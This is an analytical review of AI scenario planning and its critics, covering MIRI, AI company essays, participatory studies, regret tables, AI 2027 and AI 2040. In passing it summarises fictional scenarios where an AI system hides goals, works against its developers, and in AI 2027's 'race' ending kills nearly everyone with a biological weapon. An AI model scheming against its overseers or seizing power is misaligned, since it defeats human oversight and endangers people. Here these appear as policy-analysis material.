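| MIRI, *The Problem* | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity | Governments, by agreeing on an "off switch" for AI development | Almost certain catastrophe |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Growth and abundance | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Stagnation |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* | Technology serves marginalised communities, which may also refuse it | The communities themselves | Deeper inequality |

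Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people follow its advice. This defines the word too broadly, since a doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation doesn't think the death is inevitable. MIRI wants to halt AI development and DAIR thinks that not building a system can be the right choice, so both evidently believe that people can stop it. However, each text does offer only one way to avoid the future it describes. Scenario teams should avoid the same fault, because a set of scenarios in which only one policy ever works promotes that policy.

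An earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, is better evidence of a belief in inevitability. It examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments portrayed AI as inevitable and disruptive.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looked at how the heads of AI companies write about the future. The paper covers two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI (about 1,000 words) and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic (about 10,000 words). The two companies compete and have different attitudes to risk, so a pattern found in both essays is less likely to come from one person's style.

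Barkett read the essays closely and found four rhetorical moves in both. They disclaim hype and then make enormous predictions. They present AI as the next step in human history. They acknowledge risks, but the risks don't alter their conclusions. They also make their writers' companies seem necessary without mentioning investors or competitors. Altman, for example, sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". Barkett points out that this hides the choices and money behind the research, and the risk that it could have failed.

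The case against Amodei is weaker. He wrote that humanity was heading towards democracy "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", which is a real qualification. Barkett argues that a hedge only counts if it narrows the later claims or admits alternatives. But Amodei also listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of physical experiments, and forecast 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. That is a huge claim, but arguably narrower than it would have been without the limits. Barkett acknowledges having no evidence of how readers responded to either essay.

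Scenario writers can reply that some progress is predictable, and that the European "Plateau" story went wrong in 2026 because it departed from the trends. They can also point out that a good scenario set already presents turning points as choices, as Barkett recommends. For example, in the European "Unstable pause", an international agreement limits what AI companies may release. The British set is more open to the criticism because its writers grouped the futures by how far AI has progressed and assumed that the British government takes no new action in any of them.

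### Who makes the decisions

In both essays, people in poorer countries benefit from AI but have no part in deciding what it should do. Amodei suggests that AI could raise incomes in sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level within a decade. Barkett objects that Africans appear in this future as a reason for building AI and never as people who might want something else.

The Centre for Future Generations' nine yes-or-no parameters follow a similar pattern. Three name the United States and China. The public appears in one, as people who can download a powerful model. None covers workers striking, voters electing a party hostile to AI, or African governments refusing to buy American systems. The British team did include a public backlash against automation in one of its 2023 scenarios.

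The best defence of scenarios that centre on a few actors is that the most influential actors deserve the most attention. A few companies in two countries build the most capable systems, and a scenario in which Bolivia sets the pace of AI research would be hard to believe. This defence works well for the question of who builds AI, but poorly for the question of who uses it and on what terms, because many more people can affect that. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of the Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, which demanded rules on AI in 2023.

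A team could therefore choose its actors separately for each uncertainty. For AI capabilities, the actors might be companies, chip makers and the governments that fund or restrain them. For adoption, they would include unions, insurers, courts and hospital managers.

### Premises about intelligence and catastrophe

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched for unstated assumptions in academic papers about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. In September 2024 they found 233 records in two large databases of academic journals. They removed 45 duplicates, then kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a shared list of questions.

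They found three main weaknesses:

- **Intelligence.** Many papers treat AI as a rival that overtakes people. Some also assume that it will become conscious, without explaining how better performance would lead to consciousness.
- **Probability.** Many papers calculate dates or risks from very little evidence. One puts the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5 per cent, and assumes that it would threaten humanity as soon as it existed.
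- **Material conditions.** Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, institutions or politics that AI development depends on.

The point about consciousness is correct, but it weakens the scenarios less than it seems to, because an AI system could be dangerous without being conscious. The European "Diplomacy" scenario, for example, does not depend on whether its runaway agent feels anything.

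The point about material conditions applies poorly to the main scenario sets. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, yet they included only papers from indexed journals. The British and European teams wrote about investment, scarce computing power and rivalry between states, the kinds of conditions the journal papers left out. Bareis and colleagues also think scenarios are more open to argument than numerical predictions, whose apparent precision gives forecasters undeserved authority.

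Assumptions can also enter policy. In 2023 an American executive order used 10²⁶ computing operations as a threshold for regulating AI models. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that such a rule equates more computing power with more capability, and more capability with more danger. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic support their objection, because most of the company's 2026 models fell below that threshold.

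But the same figures weaken one of the sceptics' arguments. The philosopher Thorstad, whom Bareis and colleagues cite with approval, doubted that AI could improve at an accelerating rate, partly because engineers are finding it harder to make chips smaller and denser. If most of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, limits on chips are less of an obstacle than they seemed.

Critics also make assumptions about intelligence. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argued that AI is a tool which people direct, and that language models only recombine the texts they learned from, like a "stochastic parrot". But OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture that was not in any existing text. A scenario team that had adopted Rehak's premise would have ruled out such a proof. Rehak's political argument, that companies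 should answer for what their AI systems do, doesn't depend on this premise.

Scenarios have the advantage that readers can see many of their premises and reject them. A reader who doubts that the system in the British "Take-Off" scenario would have hidden goals can ask what the same world would be like if the system did as it was told. Readers have more trouble with premises applied before the scenarios are written, such as the rules for discarding combinations.

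### A society that holds still

Jedlička studied two accounts of gradual catastrophe. In one, by Kasirzadeh, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up and reinforce each other until society collapses. In the other, by Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and institutions gradually stop serving human interests.

Jedlička chose these accounts as typical of their kind and compared them with findings from history and the social sciences. In both, the feedback loops only make matters worse. People lose their jobs and their influence, but they don't organise effectively to get them back. Jedlička thinks this is unlikely, and describes several ways in which society could change the course of events:

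- People react to what they believe about AI, which may differ from what it does. If the public blames AI for job losses, the anger is real even if bad management caused them.
- Groups that lose from AI may organise against it, while those who earn their living from it organise to defend it.
- Early decisions can be hard to reverse. In 1846 the British parliament settled a dispute between rival railway gauges, and later builders had to live with the result.
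- The United States, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions, so AI will spread at different speeds.
- Some people will become attached to AI companions, while others will resent AI that seems to limit their freedom.

A public backlash against mass unemployment could greatly change the British "Transformation Economy" scenario. If accountants and lawyers went on strike, a new party won seats by promising to tax automation, and firms became nervous about replacing staff, adoption might drop from 5 to 2 while AI stayed just as capable. The British set doesn't include a future like this, in which AI is very capable but organisations don't use it much.

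Some of Jedlička's historical cases, however, show that people resist new machines but give much less reason to think that they succeed. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, but Jedlička concedes that the direct impact was often short-lived. Factories and farms kept mechanising.

Kulveit and colleagues had also considered a revolt, but they assumed that security forces with advanced AI could contain it. That assumption about power is debatable.

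Scenarios that assume society won't change can also be useful, because a story about where present trends lead if nobody resists can help people decide whether to resist. Such a story misleads only when readers treat it as the most likely future. Jedlička also acknowledges that the paper offers no systematic procedure for building scenarios. AI companions might make people loyal to AI or turn them against it, so a writer could use the same list to justify almost any ending.

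### What the British set leaves out

The Government Office for Science calls its own framing "techno-political", and it leaves effects on society such as inequality for policymakers to work out.

A tool for testing policy has to leave some factors out. Adding inequality as a seventh uncertainty with five levels would have multiplied the number of possible profiles by five, and officials would still have wanted only a handful of scenarios. The team could also argue that inequality largely results from factors the tool already covers, such as who controls AI and how many workers it replaces.

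That argument rests on the assumption that inequality is only a result and can't affect anything else in the scenario. But anger about unequal gains could lead voters to restrict AI, which would change adoption and perhaps international cooperation. A team that leaves inequality out as a cause has taken a position on how politics works, even if it only wanted to save space.

Officials can check how much the omission matters without writing a new set of scenarios. They could take one scenario, write one version with a narrow gap between rich and poor and another with a wide gap, and ask whether they would choose the same policy in both. If they would, the simpler set is good enough for that decision.

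A biased scenario can still be plausible. Shell had an obvious interest in the oil market when its planners warned of a supply disruption, which then occurred. But an interest is a reason to look for missing futures that would conflict with it. If an AI company wrote a set of scenarios, for example, readers might check whether it included a future in which governments limit the company's products and people are better off.

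### Whether the critics are less selective

If every account of the future is selective and political, the critics' accounts are too. Oldenburg and Papyshev favour pragmatism, by which they mean judging AI policy by its observable outcomes. This seemingly neutral standard gives more weight to harms that have already happened, because nobody can observe the outcome of a policy against a disaster that has yet to occur.

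Bareis and colleagues want to move attention from the worst possible consequences to how companies and governments use AI now. They argue that attention is limited, so time spent on extinction leaves less for present problems. That may be true of a newspaper's front page, but it is less clear for governments. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, the UK AI Security Institute works on loss of control as well as misuse and bias.

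The critics who map ideologies also disagree about who belongs to which camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose Andreessen to represent people who dismiss warnings about catastrophe, but Bareis and colleagues say that his political connections helped bring the existential-risk agenda into American policymaking.

A scenario team can't become neutral by adopting its critics' point of view, although that doesn't refute the criticisms. A team that started from DAIR's philosophy would write more about communities that refuse AI, and might well leave out a war over Taiwan.

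### Scenarios that change the future

A published scenario may help to bring about the future it describes, an effect sociologists call a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

Suppose a popular story has China starting a secret AI project in 2028. American officials find the story convincing and start their own project. Chinese officials, who had no such plan before, learn of it and start one too. But the story could instead frighten both governments into agreeing on inspections, so that neither starts a project.

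Jedlička considers both possibilities and uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect extremely advanced AI. This change could come before the technology and even prevent it.

Warnings about AI have reached politicians. In a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" from a public statement by AI experts. But warnings can influence speeches without changing events. Bareis and colleagues also cite a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI, which the state's governor vetoed. Even Shell's planners struggled to influence decisions within their own company.

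Scenario authors have mostly answered this worry through the way they design their scenarios. The British set leaves new policy to its readers, so its bleaker scenarios are meant not to come true. Wack wanted his scenarios to change how managers saw the world. Organisers at the Berlin research group SCRIPTS go further in *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026), an account of a scenario workshop, suggesting that people have to believe in a better future before it can emerge.

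These answers work better for domestic problems than for international races. A British minister who reads about mass unemployment has good reason to prevent it, but a defence planner who reads about an arms race may decide to start arming early. The Centre for Future Generations' "Arms race" scenario at least ends with a truce and outside inspectors, so readers also see how a race could end.

A randomised test of the kind suggested for "Plateau" and "Take-off" could show whether a story about a race changes the policies that officials support. It would still be hard to judge afterwards whether a warning was right. If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the scenario may have been wrong, or people may have heeded the warning and prevented it.

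### Changing who writes

One remedy is to let other people write the scenarios. Barnett and colleagues examined how far this has happened in computing research. They reviewed 59 papers published between 2015 and early 2025, just over a third of them mainly about AI, and sorted them by how much say the participants had:

| Level | What participants do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank or comment on what researchers give them | 21 |
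| Include | Change options that researchers have written | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design the work and decide its outcome | 5 |

The other three papers involved only their authors. Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers at the "consult" level. People without professional expertise wrote all the scenarios at the "own" level. In one of these projects, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed which technologies would help them.

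But owning a scenario doesn't give people power over the technology. A village can describe exactly the energy system it wants and still find nobody willing to build it.

#### A survey of 119 people

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (*Anticipating impacts*, 2024) asked residents of the European Union to write stories about how generative AI, which produces text, images and video, might harm the news. In August and September 2023, they collected 156 stories from news consumers, professional content creators and technology developers. They removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that a chatbot might have written, leaving 119.

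News consumers, content creators and developers all wrote about job losses, fake news and a more divided society. The consumers wrote more about mental health and whether they could trust what they read, and the creators wrote in more detail about falling standards in journalism. Only the developers mentioned hacking and other security problems.

Some participants proposed policies that the researchers had not seen in the debate about the EU's AI law. One idea was to let only vetted people use generative AI, and another was to keep it out of news about politics and war. The researchers also asked about a rule already in the draft law that would require labels on AI-generated content. Between 34 and 44 per cent of each group thought it would be highly effective against the harm in their story. Among content creators, 29 per cent thought it would have no effect, often because they expected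 readers to ignore the labels or malicious users to leave them off.

The instructions probably influenced these results. The researchers told each group to write about a main character in their own role, so developers wrote about developers, and security unsurprisingly came up. Before they started, participants also read that generative AI has problems with accuracy, attribution and bias, and inaccuracy became one of the most common themes.

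The sample was also narrow. About 89 per cent of the writers were white, and 71 per cent had a university degree. None of the writers mentioned the environmental harm of AI, which experts often raise. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that stories like these should add to expert assessments without replacing them.

#### Dialogues in six countries

Barkett's complaint about poorer countries is easier to judge when people from those countries take part. In *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags describe dialogues with 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia in the second half of 2024. Participants discussed either generative AI or technology that analyses faces.

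Small groups tried the technology, chose a question such as what would happen if the police used facial analysis, mapped the consequences, and voted on which mattered most. They then described a future they wanted and worked backwards to the measures it would need.

In a survey afterwards, 93 per cent of those who had discussed generative AI wanted legally binding rules, as did 96 per cent of those who had discussed facial analysis. At least three-quarters of participants in every country thought the technology they had discussed could be part of a desirable future if certain conditions were met.

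The national differences don't divide simply between rich and poor countries. Barkett cites research suggesting that people in the global South tend to favour caution and local control, but in the dialogues, Germans and Indians were more critical of facial analysis than Bolivians, Nigerians and Japanese. Participants in Nigeria and Bolivia said they would trust the companies that develop AI to make it safe, which a scenario writer in London trying to represent Nigerians might not have expected.

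These results can't represent six nations, because there were fewer than 50 participants per country on average and many had volunteered. The organisers also chose the topics and the "what if" questions in advance. Participants could say how the police should use facial analysis but weren't asked whether anyone should build superintelligence. Near-universal support for binding rules doesn't settle what the rules should be or who should pay to enforce them.

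#### A workshop in Berlin

In May 2026 SCRIPTS brought together 17 people, including a retired IT specialist and the head of AI at a Bavarian company, to imagine life with AI in 2036. Science-fiction writers coached them. The organisers gave the participants two and a half hours and asked one group for a dystopia, another for a utopia and a third for something in between.

The dystopia began in a robot doctor's waiting room. In the mixed future, children at one school learned with a public AI system, while wealthier parents at another school paid for better models. In the utopia, AI helped pupils learn, and it reduced bureaucracy so much that a town could build a skate park in record time.

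The two schools suggest that the British set could usefully include differences in access within a country. Its access scale mostly concerns whether a few companies and countries control AI or many do. A country could score well on that scale even if rich children had much better AI tutors than poor ones, a gap an education minister would want to know about.

The group writing the utopia found that it first had to break up monopolies, share out the profits of technology companies and introduce a basic income. Like most of the British team's experts in 2023, the group thought a good future would need new policies, but it wrote them into the story. These were left-wing policies, whereas Andreessen would have started a utopia by removing regulations.

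One participant remarked on how strongly people's worldviews affected the causes they imagined. New writers had brought new assumptions, and 17 people could not establish in an afternoon whose assumptions were right.

A scenario team could make better use of such differences by giving several groups the same list of factors. Trade unionists, AI engineers and Kenyan officials could each go through the nine European parameters and cross out the combinations they find impossible. If all three groups crossed out the same combination, the team could leave it out with some confidence, but if only the engineers did, the team should probably write a scenario for it.

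## The case for presenting several futures, and its limits

Groups with different worldviews will keep ruling out different futures, but governments still have to make decisions about AI. The usual advice is to test those decisions on several futures, because experts dispute how likely each future is and a policy that works well in one can fail in another. Officials who pick a policy for the future they consider most likely may therefore choose badly.

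The evidence for the first step is good. The economists in the Chicago Fed survey, for example, disagreed widely about how likely slow AI progress is. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions. The strength of the second step depends on the policy. Paying a few engineers to test AI models is useful in almost any future, so officials don't need to compare scenarios before approving it. The value of licensing AI developers depends more on which future arrives, so comparing scenarios is more useful for that decision.

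Sarma and colleagues make the same case to American policymakers. They would ask "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" instead of when AGI will arrive. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some policies, such as employing government staff who can evaluate AI systems, are worth having whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others suit only one timetable. Imposing strict safety requirements in the next few years makes sense if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is further away.

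Sarma and colleagues would let employment policy respond to measurable job losses, but better unemployment insurance takes years to legislate, so a country has to start before the losses appear. Acting early also has risks. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions those rules prevent.

They also suggest agreeing in advance on signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. If progress continued at the pace METR reported in November, models would complete tasks that take people two working weeks with a success rate of about 50% by around May 2027. But Sarma and colleagues warn against having such signs automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed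 policy dramatically.

The British Government Office for Science similarly argues that scenarios expose blind spots and that a shared set gives departments a common baseline. It also contends that more data and calculated probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. That is too strong, since eighteen months of data were enough to rule out the European "Plateau" story with its original dates. The office also wants officials to distinguish plausible futures from probable ones, which they can hardly do without some view of the probabilities.

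### A worked example of regret

In this invented example, a government is choosing between three responses to AI. Option A relies on existing regulators and costs almost nothing. Option B is a large programme designed for very capable AI. Option C is a smaller programme that the government can expand quickly. The table shows each option's score in three futures, with its regret in brackets. Higher scores are better, and regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score in the same future.

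| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 (0) | 6 (1) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| Option B | 2 (8) | 5 (2) | 9 (0) | 8 |
| Option C | 7 (3) | 7 (0) | 6 (3) | 3 |

If progress is rapid, B scores 9 and A scores 0, so a government that had chosen A would have a regret of 9. A cautious government could choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is C. If a score of 5 counts as acceptable, C is also the only robust policy, because A and B each score below 5 in one future.

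An official who looked only at the moderate future would see C at 7 and A at 6, and might choose A because it is simpler to run. The full table shows that A fails completely if progress is rapid.

But the choice of futures can also decide the answer:

| Futures considered | Largest regret of A | Largest regret of B | Largest regret of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 9 | 8 | 3 | C |
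| Slow and moderate | 1 | 8 | 3 | A |
| Moderate and rapid | 9 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Slow and rapid | 9 | 8 | 3 | C |

Whoever picks the futures can therefore make any of the three options come out best, and may do so in good faith. The British health department had a reason for keeping only the three scenarios with more advanced AI, but leaving out the slow future in this example would have changed the government's choice from C to B.

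The list of options also matters. Suppose someone proposes option D, which scores 0 with slow or moderate progress and 15 with rapid progress. D's largest regret is 10, so the government rejects it. But D raises the best score for rapid progress from 9 to 15, which increases C's largest regret to 9 and leaves B's at 8. The government therefore switches from C to B, even though it rejected D. Anyone using regret should check whether small changes to the list of futures or the list of options would change the choice.

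### How many futures to present

As a rule of thumb, scenario planners avoid presenting two scenarios because readers tend to treat them as the good one and the bad one. They also avoid three, because readers choose the middle one and treat it as a forecast, and large sets, because few readers can keep a dozen stories in mind.

These rules come mostly from custom. The warning about two scenarios is plausible, and AI 2027, a well-known story with two endings, illustrates it. Its website colours one ending red, and the writers added the other to show a more hopeful outcome. Yet *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, so a reader who takes the second for the good future has missed a serious danger.

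The warning about presenting three scenarios has some indirect support. Consumer researchers have found that people often prefer the middle of three products, a pattern called the compromise effect. The economists in the Chicago Fed survey also gave their highest average probability to the middle vignette, but they may have thought it the most likely. A shopper choosing a camera is also in a different position from an official reading about AI. A direct test would show some people slow, moderate and rapid progress, and others moderate, rapid and very rapid progress. If the second group favoured rapid progress more than the first group did, the scenario's middle position would probably be the cause.

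The upper limit on the number of scenarios has a firmer basis in psychology, because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. But laboratory tests of memory don't determine the right number, since officials can reread a document. The European team's maximum of ten was a judgement about its readers. Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment also suggested that more scenarios don't automatically make readers more cautious.

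A better approach is to ask whether adding another future would change the decision. In the regret example, the moderate future could be dropped because C wins with or without it, but the slow and rapid futures both have to stay. A department making a different policy decision might need a different pair. The Government Office for Science wants one broad set of futures to serve every department, so it encourages each department to write its own more specific vignettes.

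#### Dator's four archetypes

A rule proposed by the futurist Jim Dator forces some variety by having a team write at least one story for each of four types of future, even if its members find one of them unlikely. Ackerman (2025), in *The Workflow as Medium*, summarises the types as growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. Growth means continued expansion, and collapse means that society breaks down. In a discipline future, people live under tight control because something is scarce. In a transformation future, people's values change fundamentally.

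Sorting the published AI scenarios this way is rough, but it shows which types of future are missing. Four of the five British scenarios are mainly about how much growth AI brings and who benefits. "Take-Off" comes closest to transformation, and none of the five is clearly a collapse or discipline future. The European endings include all four types, with "Hot war" as a collapse and "Unstable pause" as a form of discipline.

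The rule of covering all four types is also a custom, and it only guarantees that the stories differ in what happens to society. A team could write all four and have superintelligence arrive in 2030 in every one. To vary the technology too, the team could combine each type with slow and fast technical progress, which gives eight possible stories, and then drop the ones that don't affect its decision. Ackerman used the types to plan two graphic novellas about AI, each with a branching plot, and left it to later research to study how readers respond.

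### One future in detail: AI 2027

Some forecasters prefer to work out a single future in depth. The best-known example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), which Kokotajlo wrote with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research. China steals one of its models in early 2027, and by the end of that year AI is far better than people at every mental task.

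Before then, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is working against them, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on. By 2030 AI systems have built enough robots and factories to do without people, and they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works.

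The writers wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal was accuracy, and they wanted readers to be able to check years later who had been right.

AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, gives another reason to write scenarios in detail. The team tried to write an ending in which a slowdown gave people plenty of time to make AI safe, but Lifland recalled that they could not find political events that would make such a long slowdown believable. A one-paragraph scenario called "international slowdown" would have hidden that difficulty. The failure might reflect only the team's own ideas about politics, but it gave them a specific problem to work on.

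A detailed scenario can also leave out too many extraordinary events, as Lifland explained with a small calculation. If an extraordinary event, such as a war, has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. The most likely single path is therefore calmer than the future will probably be. A set of scenarios can solve this by including an extraordinary event in some stories but not others. A single story must either include one or omit it, and Lifland thought that AI 2027 probably had too few such events.

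#### The critics and the replies

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the psychologist and AI critic Marcus accepted that the story was vivid but called it fiction. He objected that it neither described other scenarios nor estimated their likelihood. He calculated that if the story required eight independent developments, each with a 5 per cent chance, its probability would be about one in 26 billion.

The multiplication is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent figure. If each step has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 1 in 256 chance. At 80 per cent, it has about a 1 in 6 chance. The steps also aren't independent, because AI that has automated programming makes the next advance in AI research more likely. An official worried about losing control of AI needs the combined probability of all paths to that outcome, and AI 2027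 describes only one.

Marcus also doubted that AI agents would help AI researchers much by the end of 2025, and expected them to remain at the demonstration stage for years. By late 2026, agents were speeding up research at leading companies. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the story. If that continued, the superintelligence that the story places in December 2027 would arrive between about spring 2028 and early 2029. The project is assessing its own forecast, but the story has clearly been closer to events than Marcus expected.

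The second ending, which he acknowledged in a footnote, only partly addresses his complaint about missing alternatives. The two endings share everything up to the vote in 2027, including the speed of progress and the race with China. Neither would help an official who expects AI to improve slowly. Lifland said the team added the hopeful ending partly to avoid seeming too sure of the other one.

The story's title caused more confusion about probability. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers wrongly implied that the writers had been confident about 2027. It was their mode, meaning the single likeliest year, while their medians were later. These invented probabilities show how the two can differ:

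| Year AGI arrives | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of that year | 18% | 16% | 13% | 10% | 43% |
| Chance by the end of that year | 18% | 34% | 47% | 57% | 100% |

The most likely year for AGI is 2027, but there is an 82 per cent chance that it arrives later, and the median is 2030. When the team published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's actual median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. Alexander had suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the story be read as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

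The writers had stated their uncertainty, but many readers took away a single year. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone that a year or two remained. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable and pointed to the team's published probabilities, but the commenter replied that many people had read it the same way. A second story, set in 2035, might have corrected that impression better than a graph in an appendix. Sarma and colleagues think the dispute matters little to planners, because 2027 and 2030 are both soon.

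The team hoped other people would write the missing futures, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Lifland was disappointed, and thought there were few good ones given how much attention the story received. Organisations that want a range of futures will probably have to pay people to write them.

### Scenario scrutiny and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project also uses detailed stories to test policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each stage, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company is still acting in its own interests.

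Writing a scenario can reveal what a proposal depends on, such as a plan to retrain office workers whose jobs AI has taken over. In a scenario where AI can do nearly all office work, the workers retrain as electricians and carers. The writer then has to decide whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long it will be before AI researchers build robots that can do them too. If the robots arrive two years later, the programme has prepared people for jobs that are about to disappear. The proposal might still work in a slower future, but its supporters now know that it depends on the robots taking longer to arrive.

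The project's writers found a fault of this kind in their own plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, then realised that neither could check whether the other was keeping to it, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it.

The result was *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments agree to delay it until 2040. The plan depends on working with China, an option Marcus had complained that *AI 2027* never considered.

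Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Alexander, describes the agreement, under which the two countries control the supply of new AI chips, trace nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The team estimates that inspectors would find 98.5 per cent of the chips. It assumes that China hides the other 1.5 per cent and uses them to train military AI, which would take more than ten years to become a decisive threat. This is one reason the slowdown can't last indefinitely. A bare call for a treaty with China would not include a deadline or give critics specific estimates to dispute, such as the 98.5 per cent or the ten years.

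Failing to write any believable story in which a policy works is stronger evidence about the policy than succeeding. A writer who fails has found a serious problem, but a skilled writer can succeed with many bad policies. The AI Futures Project accepts that a good story isn't enough to justify a policy. Alexander explains that in AI 2040, America makes wise choices because the writers decided it would, while other countries behave realistically.

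That assumption is reasonable in advice to the American government, because such advice has to describe what would happen if it were followed. It leaves open how likely the government is to follow the advice, and several readers thought the politics were the weak point. One asked why the government in the story never takes over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are. Another argued that every scenario takes for granted who has the authority to decide and enforce. Replying to a reader who thought leaders often act irrationally, Kokotajlo said that a plan is weaker if it needs a major power to act against its own incentives, though this may not be enough to rule it out. According to Lawfare's description of a July interview, he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A.

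AI 2040 also tests its plan mainly in a world where superintelligence is close. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what the downsides of the plan would be if AI progress was slower than expected. Alexander concedes in the main post that if only a few impressive inventions are coming in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". In that future, governments would have spent years hunting for chips and delaying useful products to prevent a danger that was still distant. With a regret table, they would have to estimate the size of this loss before they signed.

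Scrutinizing a single story and testing options across several are therefore more useful together. Testing requires someone to score each option in each future, and a detailed story is one of the better ways to find out whether option C deserves a 6 or a 2 if progress is rapid. The project presents scrutiny as a way to strengthen individual plans, and scenario planning as a way to explore what might happen. It describes fixing on one story as perhaps the biggest risk of its method, and recommends writing many stories with different starting points.

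### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

In 2001, climate researchers argued about whether scenarios should have probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had recently published a large set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It gave them no probabilities and stated that none was the most likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers need to know how probable dangerous warming is. He argued that if the experts wouldn't estimate this, people who knew less would make their own guesses.

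Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that assigning probabilities to them would make speculation look like measurement. They argued that the probabilities used in natural science don't transfer to social questions. A physicist can repeat an experiment and count the results, but nobody can rerun the twenty-first century, and future emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet.

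Wigley and Raper (2001) did what Schneider had predicted. They needed probabilities to estimate future warming for a paper published in *Science* that July. Because the IPCC had provided none, they treated all 35 of the emissions scenarios they used as equally likely.

Weighting scenarios equally still assigns them probabilities. The chance of each kind of future then depends on how many scenarios of that kind the writers happened to produce, which can be arbitrary. Progress slows in two of the five British scenarios, so equal weights give a slowdown a 40 per cent chance. Only one of the ten European endings has a lasting stall, so a stall gets 10 per cent. The teams define these futures differently, but neither intended its count to be a forecast.

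Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about repeated trials is weaker than their point about choices. The IPCC's *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities are not Always Explicitly Distinguished* explains that an endless series of identical trials is a "heuristic device", an idealisation that helps scientists measure uncertainty. A probability can also describe how strongly someone believes something on the available evidence, as when weather forecasters and bookmakers give odds on events that will happen only once.

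Human choices are harder to assign probabilities to, because a published probability may change them. If experts gave an American–Chinese AI treaty a 5 per cent chance, negotiators might give up, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains. Lempert and colleagues, writing about climate policy, described a further limit. Probability estimates can help to show which uncertainties matter most and when a scenario departs from past trends, they wrote, but decision-makers may have good reason to expect this century to differ from the last.

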